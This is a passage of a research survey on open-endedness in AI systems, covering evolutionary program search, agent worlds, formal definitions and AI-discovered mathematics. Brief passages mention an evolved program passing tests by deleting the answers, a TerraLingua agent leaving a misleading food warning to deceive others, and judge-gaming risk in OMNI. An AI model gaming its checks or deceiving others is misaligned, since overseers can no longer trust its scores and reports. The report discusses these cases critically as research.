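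AlphaEvolve (2025), Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses the same loop with stronger models and an archive influenced by MAP-Elites. FunSearch evolved one short function at a time, but AlphaEvolve can change whole programs hundreds of lines long. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. One of its scheduling rules recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

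In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, people choose the problem and write the scorer, and neither changes during the search. The systems are therefore very capable directed searches, though they use an open-ended method, an archive that keeps a variety of approaches.

Work in 2026 has made more of the loop editable. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, evolve optimizers, programs that look for the best solution to a numerical problem. One language-model agent edits the optimizer's code. Another edits the first agent's instructions and its own, an approach that builds on earlier agents that rewrite themselves. Over 100 rounds, the system keeps every version in a family tree and tends to continue from versions that score well and have few descendants. The score on each test problem is the share of the possible improvement that the optimizer achieved:

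score = (starting value − final value) / (starting value − best possible value)

If an optimizer starts at 100 on a problem whose minimum is 0 and reaches 20, it scores 0.8. The system started from a deliberately crude program and produced optimizers that beat leading human-designed ones on three types of problem.

People still supplied the test problems and the formula, and the formula only works if somebody knows the best possible value. Yu and colleagues also list the testing procedure among the files in the agents' project. Anyone who runs such a system needs to lock that file or check it afterwards, because an evolved program in the GenProg experiments earned a perfect score by deleting the answers.

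### A world without assigned goals

Lehman and colleagues suggested that inventions might keep a process going by creating a use for further inventions. For example, a door makes it worth inventing a key, which then makes it worth inventing a lock pick. *TerraLingua*, a study from March 2026, tests a version of this idea in a world where the inventions are written notes.

Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50 by 50 grid, all controlled by the same language model. At every step, an agent sees its surroundings, reads messages from its neighbours and a short memory it wrote for itself, and chooses one action. It can move, give or take energy, reproduce, or write, change or carry notes. Agents need food to survive, and none lives longer than 100 steps. Their children inherit slightly altered personality traits. The standard instructions tell agents they have no set goal, but mention exploring,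 cooperating and fighting as possibilities. Notes can outlast their writers, so later generations can read and extend them.

The researchers ran eight versions of the world, five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. A separate language model read the records afterwards. It rated how new each note was compared with earlier ones in the same run, and traced which notes had drawn on which. The researchers also calculated the complexity of the text from its vocabulary, sentence structure and predictability. Four of the versions show how much the conditions mattered:

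| Version | Average survival of the population | Notes per agent | Text complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 steps | 5.3 | 0.68 |
| Instructions that urge creativity | 108 steps | 9.6 | 0.73 |
| Agents can write notes but not read them | 2,251 steps | 3.3 | 0.60 |
| Plentiful food and a longer memory | 419 steps | 3.7 | 0.63 |

Agents told to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected food and children, and soon died out. In the standard version, the longest chain of notes that built on one another averaged 175 links. It averaged only 51 when agents couldn't read notes, even though those populations survived longest, so extra time can't explain the standard version's longer chains.

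*TerraLingua* concludes that a longer memory harmed cultural development, but its figures are mixed. With a 20-step memory and otherwise standard conditions, agents wrote fewer notes and their populations died out sooner, but their longest chains averaged 200 links.

Most notes repeated earlier ones. Others contained survival guides and schemes for sharing energy, and late in one run some agents issued commands while others answered with manifestos for freedom. The agents mostly cooperated, which the study links to the way developers train language models to be helpful. Among the exceptions, one agent left a warning that food was scarce in the south and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it wanted to keep the others away.

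These results show accumulation over a few thousand steps, which is too few to tell whether it would continue. Novelty relative to earlier notes is also an easy standard to meet. A manifesto may be new to the grid even though the model that wrote it was trained on many manifestos.

### The judge as a proxy

Agents in TerraLingua never see the judge's ratings of their notes, so they can't learn to write notes that score higher. In OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, the judge's verdicts determine which tasks the agents practise. Those verdicts are a proxy for what people would find interesting, and *OMNI* predicts that any such proxy will show its flaws once a system optimizes against it. A task generator trained to get high ratings from the judge might learn to produce tasks that the judge rates highly but people find pointless.

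OMNI's experiments didn't create pressure to game the judge. In Crafter, GPT-3 labelled tasks from a fixed list, and no part of the system learned how to get better labels. OMNI-EPIC creates a little more pressure because it discards proposals that the judge rejects, but it doesn't train the proposer to avoid rejection. The good results therefore don't answer the objection that a system could learn to game its judge, and neither paper measures whether this happened.

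There is some evidence of ordinary error in the automatic success check used by Faldor and colleagues. When they asked 50 people whether robots had completed their tasks, the answers agreed with the check 72.7 per cent of the time. Judging whether a robot crossed a bridge should be easier than judging whether the crossing was interesting. The check is at least separate from the reward, so the robots don't train against it directly.

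*OMNI* proposes that people rate the judge's verdicts and developers retrain the judge on those ratings as often as necessary. This should correct mistakes that people notice, but it brings back some of the human work the judge was meant to save.

The other worry is that a judge trained on existing writing will favour what people already know and steer the search away from odd stepping stones. Picbreeder's skull descended from pictures that looked nothing like a skull, and Earle and colleagues were still investigating why AI models don't reproduce what the site's human visitors did. Voyager's instructions also narrowed its search. *VoyagerVision* (2025) points out that they focus on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond, whereas many people play Minecraft mainly to build things.

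Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC may produce environments similar to ones in its models' training data. They say that such environments would still be useful, and that they found no matches in an online search. They also expect a growing archive of the system's own discoveries to lead the models beyond human examples, but their runs were too short to test this.

So far the judge seems to have widened the search. In Crafter, agents trained with it hardly ever practised the boring tasks but also learned roughly 68 of them, compared with about 46 for agents trained on learning progress alone. Removing the judge from OMNI-EPIC made its tasks less varied. But the longest of those runs had only 200 rounds of task proposals, and a judge's blind spots would matter most after the search had used up the ideas that people already find interesting.

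## The 2024 definition: novel and learnable to an observer

Enhanced POET's count of new problems works only for systems with walkers, and OMNI-EPIC's judge works only for tasks described in words and code, so neither can measure whether other kinds of systems are open-ended. More than 200 machine learning papers used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, but Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) complained in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* that very few papers with the phrase in their titles tried to define it.

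For an observer to consider a process open-ended, Sigaud and colleagues' own definition requires only that something the observer will find new is always still to come. The observer may be a person or a program that measures novelty. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, so an agent that keeps cycling through the same few strategies doesn't qualify. Counting does, at least for an undemanding observer, because there is always another number. Sigaud and colleagues give this example themselves and suggest that a stricter observer could ask for things that are "interestingly new", though "interestingly" would still need to be defined.

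Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a definition in 2024 that avoids the word and asks what the observer can predict.

### Two conditions on prediction

A research student might read another laboratory's papers in the order they appear. After the first *t* papers, the student tries to predict a later paper, number *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E means the average over anything random in the system.

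Hughes and colleagues call the system novel if

for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Here *t* stays fixed, meaning the student has stopped reading. For any future paper, a later one will be harder for the student to predict. Someone who knew only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder still, and modern particle physics far out of reach.

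They call the system learnable if

for every *T* and every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

In the test for learnability, the paper to be predicted stays fixed while the student reads more of the earlier papers, and each additional one must make the later paper easier to predict. A system is open-ended for a given observer if it is both novel and learnable to that observer. Counting fails the novelty requirement because anyone who has spotted the rule can predict every later number perfectly.

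The choice of loss determines what counts as interesting. The student probably cares about a paper's method and not its font, so a suitable loss would measure errors in predicting the method. Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to choose the loss in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise the student could invent a line of research without reading the laboratory's papers, then call the laboratory open-ended because the invented papers were novel and learnable.

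### Two noisy televisions

An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may watch television static forever. This is a standard problem in building curious agents.

To see how the definition handles static, suppose that each picture is a single random number with variance 1, and that the observer predicts the average of the numbers seen so far. After *t* pictures, the expected squared error is 1 + 1/*t*, which is 1.1 after 10 pictures and 1.01 after 100. The error keeps falling as the observer sees more pictures, so the static is learnable. But at any given point, the observer's expected error is the same for the next picture as for the millionth, so the static isn't novel.

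Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to a new channel with an arbitrary kind of noise. Each switch may surprise the observer, but earlier channels give no clue about later ones. Watching longer doesn't generally improve the observer's predictions, so this television isn't learnable.

### A dull process that passes

The two conditions exclude both televisions, but they don't exclude every dull process. The following example is this report's own, not one from Hughes and colleagues. A number starts at zero, and at each step a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1 is added to it. This is called a random walk. The artifacts are the successive values, and the observer's best prediction of any later value is the last value seen. If the observer has seen *t* values and predicts value *T*, there are *T* − *t* random steps in between, each of which adds 1 to the expected squared error:

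| Values seen | Expected error for value 20 | Expected error for value 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 25 |

The error rises from left to right, which makes the walk novel, and falls from top to bottom, which makes it learnable. Both inequalities also hold for all other values, so the walk counts as infinitely open-ended.

Yet the observer never learns anything lasting. The expected error for the next value is always 1, whether the observer has seen ten values or a million. Seeing more values helps the observer predict a given later value only because the last one seen is closer to it.

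This weakness affects Hughes and colleagues' argument about POET. They consider POET novel because its mutations produce new and unpredictable courses, and learnable because each mutation is small, so a course's ancestors help an observer predict what it looks like now. The same is true of a random walk. There is better evidence that POET did more than change courses at random. One example is the walkers' success on courses that direct training couldn't solve, but the two inequalities don't take such evidence into account.

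The likely repair is to subtract the part of the error that comes from chance, which no amount of learning could remove. Hughes and colleagues mention this as a practical measure, but they expect the average in their formulas to deal with noise in principle. It does so for the static, where chance adds the same error to every prediction. In a random walk, the error from chance grows the further ahead the prediction looks. Subtracting all of it, *T* − *t*, leaves an error of zero everywhere, so neither inequality holds and the walk no longer qualifies as open-ended. Subtracting only the error of a single step would leave *T* − *t* − 1, which still satisfies both inequalities.

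Bedau and Packard's neutral shadow had a similar purpose, since it showed how long components would last in a simulation by luck alone. With either method, it is hard to know what to attribute to chance. Biological mutations are also random, and a repair that subtracted all their effects could remove much of what makes evolution surprising.

### The observer and the time horizon

A system that designs ever better aircraft may be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering. Hughes and colleagues point out that a mouse would find the designs new but could never learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of flight could understand them all but wouldn't find them new. Likewise, someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go, and judged each new Go program by its win rate against that strategy, would never be surprised. An average player would be surprised at first, but eventually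 couldn't learn anything from the programs' strange moves.

Hughes and colleagues treat people as the most important observers, because people want artifacts that are valuable to them. But they allow any observer, so that the definition also covers biological evolution and systems that outgrow human understanding. A system can also observe itself, as AlphaGo does when it plays against its own policy and learns from the result. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. Such observers would agree if they all came to predict in roughly the same ideal way, for instance by considering all possible explanations and giving simpler ones more weight.

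Every real observer also has limited time, so Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them for any horizon. AdA is their example of the finite kind.

Memory sets another limit. A person who reads Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order will keep meeting new ideas, and earlier articles will help with later ones. But a reader who eventually forgets what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, however many articles they have read, and Wikipedia is then no longer learnable for them. With a narrow subject, such as one branch of cryptography, novelty runs out first because the reader can finish all the articles.

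People cope with limited memory by compressing what they know, and Hughes and colleagues also state their definition in those terms. The observer now writes each artifact down as briefly as possible, using what earlier artifacts have taught. If |*C*ₜ(*X*)| is the length in bits of the shortest description of artifact *X* that the observer can give after seeing *t* artifacts, the conditions become:

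- Novel: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* such that |*C*ₜ(*X*_*T*′)| > |*C*ₜ(*X*_*T*)|. An observer who has stopped learning will always meet later artifacts that take longer to describe.
- Learnable: for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, |*C*ₜ′(*X*_*T*)| < |*C*ₜ(*X*_*T*)|. The more artifacts the observer has seen, the shorter the description of a given later one.

A proof that would take pages to explain to a beginner may take a mathematician two lines to describe to a colleague. The description may leave out details, as long as the colleague can reconstruct the proof closely enough. Hughes and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the two versions of the definition are equivalent under suitable conditions.

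They also consider the learnability condition rather strict, because a single artifact that fails to help, or that confuses the observer, is enough to break it. A more practical version would only require such setbacks to be unlikely:

P(ℓ(*t*′, *T*) ≥ ℓ(*t*, *T*)) < δ

where P is a probability and δ a small number. Under this version, a student who occasionally reads a misleading paper could still call the laboratory's work learnable.

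### Verdicts on four kinds of system

Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to existing AI, assuming a human observer. They argue for their conclusions and did not measure anyone's predictions.

| System | Artifacts | Verdict | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Policies at successive stages of training | Open-ended | Plays only Go |
| AdA | Versions of the agent at successive stages of training | Open-ended for about a month | Range of tasks and size of the network |
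| POET | Courses paired with their walkers | Open-ended until the walkers can cross every possible terrain | How the program describes a course |
| Foundation models trained on fixed data | What the models produce | Not open-ended for an observer who can model the training data | The data don't change |

The argument that foundation models are not open-ended uses the same reasoning as the example of the television that shows static. If a model could learn the patterns in a fixed collection of data, an observer could in principle learn them too, and the model's output would then stop becoming more surprising. But no person can learn all the patterns in a large part of the internet. Hughes and colleagues therefore accept that such a model may look open-ended to people as long as the subject is broad, and say that its limits show on narrower tasks such as planning. The studies they cite for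 this are from 2023 and 2024, so these provide little evidence about current models. Hughes and colleagues also accept that companies regularly retrain models on new data, and that a model could in principle recombine ideas endlessly if something outside it checked the results.

AlphaGo is Hughes and colleagues' clearest example of an open-ended system. They consider it novel because its policies won with moves that professional players would rarely consider. It is also learnable, they say, because people can win more often against AlphaGo by studying how it plays, while AlphaGo keeps finding policies that beat them. An open-ended system can still have large gaps. Hughes and colleagues note that other researchers beat rebuilt versions of AlphaZero using strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

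### Learning Go from a machine

Hughes and colleagues cite *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) to support their statement about win rates, but that study shows something slightly different. It analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, and none of its measurements concerned games against AlphaGo.

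The researchers had KataGo, another superhuman Go program, rate each move. If KataGo's own choice gave a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gave 52 per cent, the player's move scored 100 − (55 − 52) = 97. The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat a former world champion in March 2016 and strong programs appeared the following year.

Players also began to play new sequences of moves earlier in the game. In each game, Shin and colleagues looked for the first move that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in their records. They estimated that these moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves before superhuman programs arrived, and only about 0.09 points worse afterwards, even though the other moves had themselves improved by 0.60 points.

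The players might simply have memorized the programs' favourite moves, so Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60 per cent of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too.
- Moves 21 to 50 improved, although 99 per cent of games had already left all known sequences by move 21.
- Players gave better replies when their opponents departed from the programs' preferred line, a situation in which a memorized sequence is no help.
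- The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before the change. A player who copied one of these moves no longer counted as having found something new.

These results are good evidence that people learned something general from superhuman play. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. The results also don't show learnability as Hughes and colleagues define it, which requires each further policy to make later ones easier to predict. Professional players studied finished programs and their games, not the sequence of policies AlphaGo went through in training.

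### Teaching chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested learning more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for ideas inside AlphaZero that human players didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its network's internal activity along the line it preferred with the activity along inferior lines. They then looked for candidate concepts, each defined as the simplest pattern of neurons that was more active throughout the preferred line, or less active if the plan was to avoid something.

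For each candidate concept, Schut and colleagues next took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested whether it improved more on new examples than a copy trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A further check removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

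Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

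In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square to draw a black pawn forward, then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move weakens the black king's defences just enough for White to profit from giving up the queen several moves later. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", had solved none of the four puzzles for that concept beforehand and solved two of four afterwards.

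*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a concept that a grandmaster apparently did not learn. It involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people rank these priorities differently and might need more examples.

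Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the lesson may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The researchers compared their AI student with a copy trained on random positions, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. They also selected the concepts for being teachable, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The players were among the best in the world, whereas Hughes and colleagues expect AlphaZero to stop being learnable for ordinary players.

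### Can anyone measure open-endedness?

Every definition of this kind has the problem that nobody can watch a system forever. Sigaud and colleagues suggest counting the new goals that an agent discovers or masters over time and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps rising, even as slowly as a logarithm, and not if it levels off. It can be hard to tell a curve that rises very slowly from one about to level off. For example, AdA's progress would have looked good to someone who stopped watching after two weeks.

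Sigaud and colleagues also discuss a test in which an agent first explores a world without goals and then has to perform tasks drawn at random from that world. This lets researchers compare agents that have learned very different things. But they acknowledge that the test measures how much an agent has learned, not whether it would keep learning.

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, who study artificial life, have a more basic objection: every measure relies on some model of how the system behaves, and an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model. *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry* (2020) therefore uses a definition based on models. Variation is novelty that the current model already allows for. Innovation requires a change to the model, and emergence requires a change to the concepts researchers use to build such models.

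Their example is Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which strings of code copy one another and parasites evolve to exploit them, much as in Tierra. In later work they first applied a general measure of evolutionary activity to long runs of Stringmol, then made specific measures for some of the innovations they found. They concluded that any study of open-endedness will need both steps, according to *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024).

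Hughes and colleagues disagree and think open-endedness can be measured. They argue that once researchers specify the observer, they can prove theorems about a system or test how well people predict it. They suggest asking people directly, using a language model as the judge, or training a program to predict each new artifact from the earlier ones.

Their reply works for the kinds of novelty that the loss covers. But the observer has to fix the loss before seeing the system, and Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection concerns the kinds of novelty that nobody thinks of beforehand. In Tierra, for instance, a loss based on single programs would miss cooperation between them, just as a count of genotypes would. A very general loss, such as the error in predicting a record of everything that happens, would cover cooperation, but it would also count a great deal of irrelevant detail and noise.

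### Whether the system gets better at anything

The 2024 definition does not require improvement. The random walk is as likely to go down as up, and it meets both conditions either way. Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their own definition is that it doesn't require improvement either. Zhu and Van Roy's central objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) is that an agent could produce novel and learnable policies indefinitely without learning anything that helps it perform better.

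They propose a definition for bandit problems, which take their name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". An agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, and its choices don't change the situation it faces next. The agent starts out not knowing some facts about the environment, such as which machine pays best. The bit-equivalent of a reward is the least information about those facts that an agent needs in order to earn that reward on average:

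*B*(ρ) = the smallest *I*(θ; *A*) for which the expected reward of *A* is at least ρ

θ stands for the unknown facts, *A* for the chosen action, and ρ for the reward. *I*(θ; *A*) is the mutual information between θ and *A*, the number of bits that the action reveals about the facts.

Suppose one of two machines always pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Choosing at random earns 0.5 on average, so the bit-equivalent of 0.5 is zero. Earning 1 every time requires knowing the right machine, which takes one bit. That would still take one bit if the prize were a million. With 1,024 machines and one winner, identifying the winner would take 10 bits.

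Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep increasing its reward so that the average bit-equivalent grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. This means there must always be more useful things to learn, and the agent must be able to learn them at a steady rate.

### Why ordinary bandit problems fail

With a fixed number of machines, the bit-equivalent is limited, since picking one of 1,024 machines never takes more than 10 bits. The agent may learn far more than that. If a machine always pays exactly the same amount, one try reveals that amount to infinitely many decimal places. Those extra digits are information about the environment, but they don't help the agent choose a better machine.

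Infinitely many machines aren't enough either if their average payouts are independent and come from the same distribution. After 1,000 rounds the agent has tried at most 1,000 machines, and picking the best of them takes about 10 bits. After a million rounds it takes about 20, so a thousandfold increase in rounds only doubles the bit-equivalent.

In other standard problems, the agent can't gather information quickly enough. In some, the reward depends on a fixed number of unknown quantities that the agent can observe only with random errors, so each observation improves the same estimates by less than the one before. Others involve an unknown smooth curve, which has infinitely many details, but under the usual assumptions the finer details matter so little that the agent learns less and less per round.

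### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy constructed the "insatiable linear bandit" to show that an environment can pass their test. It is like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about one in six values is positive. In every round, the agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus some noise.

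An agent that knows nothing should leave every switch off and earn zero. If it learns the value of one switch and turns it on only when the value is positive, it gains about 0.08 per round on average. There are always more switches to learn about, so the reward can keep rising, but only if the agent keeps learning.

Some familiar methods, such as Thompson sampling, fail here. Thompson sampling makes a random guess at every unknown value, based on what the agent has learned so far, and then acts as if the guess were true. With endless switches, it will always guess positive values for some that the agent has never tried. The agent turns these on and loses 1 on average for each. As the method considers more of the row, its expected reward falls without limit. An agent that considers only the first 50 switches avoids this, but its bit-equivalent can never exceed 50 bits.

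Zhu and Van Roy prove that an agent succeeds if it starts with a few switches and considers more on a suitable schedule. They also prove that no agent can do better than growth proportional to the number of rounds. A version in which every reward is 0 or 1 also passes the test, so the rewards don't need to be unlimited.

This definition excludes the random walk, which offers no reward to improve, but it includes an agent that works its way along the row of switches. The switches are all the same kind of thing, so the agent keeps improving forever without doing anything a person would call inventive. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that their definition covers only bandit problems, in which actions have no lasting effects, and that their successful agent needs a schedule chosen in advance. The definition also requires a reward, so it can't be used to judge Picbreeder, whose visitors had no common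 measure of success.

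## The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, 2024 to 2026

Hughes and colleagues wrote their definition to support an argument about the future of AI with two separate claims. The conceptual claim is that superhuman intelligence is open-ended by its nature, so an AI that stopped producing new things wouldn't count as superhuman. The practical claim is that an AI is unlikely to learn to make discoveries from a dataset collected in advance, so it will have to gather its own experience. Someone could accept the conceptual claim and still expect training on enough text to produce a superhuman AI.

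### Whether beating everyone requires endless discovery

Hughes and colleagues begin their conceptual argument by defining a superhuman intelligence as a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. They point out that people, individually and as a society, build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. An AI that couldn't do this would lack an ability that people have.

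Some superhuman systems aren't open-ended. A chess endgame table stores the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. It outplays any grandmaster in those positions and never changes. If a fixed system were just as far ahead of people at every task they perform today, such as diagnosing illnesses, drafting contracts and designing engines, it would seem to meet the definition without inventing anything.

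A defender can reply that research is also one of today's tasks, and nobody can store its answers in advance. That is true, but it doesn't fully support the conceptual claim. To outdo the best scientist who ever lived, a system would have to make more and better discoveries than fit into a single career, and it could then run out of ideas. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, it would be finitely open-ended, like AdA but with a much longer horizon. Science as a whole continues with no end in sight because each generation teaches and corrects the next. Endless novelty follows only from a stronger definition, under which a superhuman AI outdoes all of humanity over unlimited time.

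The choice of observer is a bigger problem for the claim. Hughes and colleagues conclude that progress toward superhuman AI requires systems whose artifacts are novel and learnable for a human observer. But they also warn that the artifacts may become too complex for people to understand, and that the system would then no longer be open-ended for a human observer. A machine whose theorems nobody could follow would still be better at mathematics than any person. They could name a different observer, such as the AI itself, which might have a larger memory and keep learning after people had stopped. This would preserve the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, but it would no longer imply that people could learn anything from the machine. Learnability for humans makes more sense as a condition on AI worth building, which is how Hughes and colleagues use it when they discuss safety.

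According to Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as search and argue that a suitable open-ended search will lead to steadily stronger general performance. They therefore identify superintelligence with "super-creativity". If the argument about search is right, open-ended search would be enough to reach superhuman ability. But the conceptual claim requires that nothing else would be enough, and the endgame table shows that this is false at least for narrow tasks.

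### Why a dataset might not teach discovery

Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone could efficiently assemble in advance the data needed to train a superhuman AI. They concede that it is possible in principle, because if anyone ever builds such an AI, it will have learned from some total body of data that somebody could have collected beforehand. Critics sometimes take the claim to be stronger than this.

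Hughes and colleagues give two reasons. First, discovery depends on what came before. A result that surprises an observer today won't surprise the same observer tomorrow, so a system has to keep adapting to what it has already produced and to what its observers have learned. They call open-endedness "experiential" for this reason. Second, a system could learn the skill of discovery from a dataset only if the dataset showed many discoveries being made, and people seldom record that process neatly. A published proof, for example, leaves out the months of failed attempts. They would rather build the process of discovery into the system, following the scientific method.

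These reasons apply to different things. A model might learn the skill of discovery from a fixed dataset and then adapt to new results by reading them, without further training. Hughes and colleagues allow for this when they accept that a model could recombine ideas endlessly if something outside it checked the results. The practical claim therefore depends mostly on the shortage of good records.

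Cao and Yang see the same shortage. Mathematics texts use eigenvalues, and physics texts use entropy, as established tools, so a model trained on them gets few examples of people inventing concepts. Cao and Yang propose creating those examples. One might begin with several problems that are awkward to state in the old terms, then introduce a definition, and end with later problems that the definition makes easy. If training on such examples worked, a model could learn from a collected dataset part of what Hughes and colleagues expect to come from experience, although a person or an AI would first have to write them.

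An earlier version of the practical claim appeared in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) by Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette. Hughes and colleagues cite it for the idea that a system must learn what data to learn from. Rocktäschel co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weak evidence for the claim. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued similarly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that data from people can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that agents will have to learn mainly by acting and observing the consequences.

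Cao and Yang also describe a theoretical result by Avestimehr and colleagues that seems to limit what a system can learn from itself. If a model retrains on its own output, and each round only changes the probabilities of outputs it could already produce, it can never find anything outside that original range. Strictly speaking, nothing is outside the range of a language model that samples from every possible next word, because it gives every text some tiny probability. The result matters in practice if the range includes only texts likely enough to turn up in a search of realistic length. On that reading, it favours systems that get information from outside, for example from experiments or from people.

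### The forecast of a plateau

Along with the practical claim, Hughes and colleagues forecast in 2024 that foundation models "trained on passive data by scaling alone" would soon stop improving much and wouldn't reach superhuman intelligence. Passive data here means material that people collect in advance, rather than material a model obtains through its own actions. One of their reasons was that developers might soon run out of good text and images.

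AI as a whole hasn't levelled off since then, but the forecast was only about training on collected text, and the leading developers no longer rely on that alone. They commonly follow it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program or another model can score. The model then learns partly from its own experience, as Hughes and colleagues recommended.

Rapid progress therefore neither refutes nor confirms the forecast. Developers may have turned to reinforcement learning because gains from collected text were shrinking, or because it added further gains while those from text were still large. A fair test would compare increasingly large models trained only on collected text. People could still disagree about the result, because the forecast didn't include a date or a measure that should stop rising.

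### 372 mathematical problems

The most striking evidence about the practical claim came from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made partial progress on 372 unsolved problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most thorough chatbot service.

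Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the collection in *On mass-produced math* and found that the model completely solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Of the 372, 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others proved or disproved a general statement by argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

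One of the proofs concerns polynomial equations. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They couldn't extend this result to fractions because the obvious approach needed a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, and nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula.

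Another result is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip, but the model's proof rules them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI says this proof didn't come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computation.

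### What is public about the model's training

Very little about the model is public. OpenAI's statement gives the amount of computation and summarizes the model's reasoning on ten problems, but doesn't mention training. Leech and colleagues add that only those ten problems come with the prompts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the model's architecture or training data and so couldn't judge whether its ability extended beyond mathematics. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he wrote that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence, or only a clever use of Lean and machine-generated data in a field where computers can check the answers.

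The second possibility would help Hughes and colleagues' case, although Marcus meant it to sound less impressive, because a model that had practised on proofs it generated itself and a checker marked would have learned from its own experience. If OpenAI instead trained the model only on collected text, the results would count heavily against the practical claim. OpenAI hasn't said which is closer to the truth.

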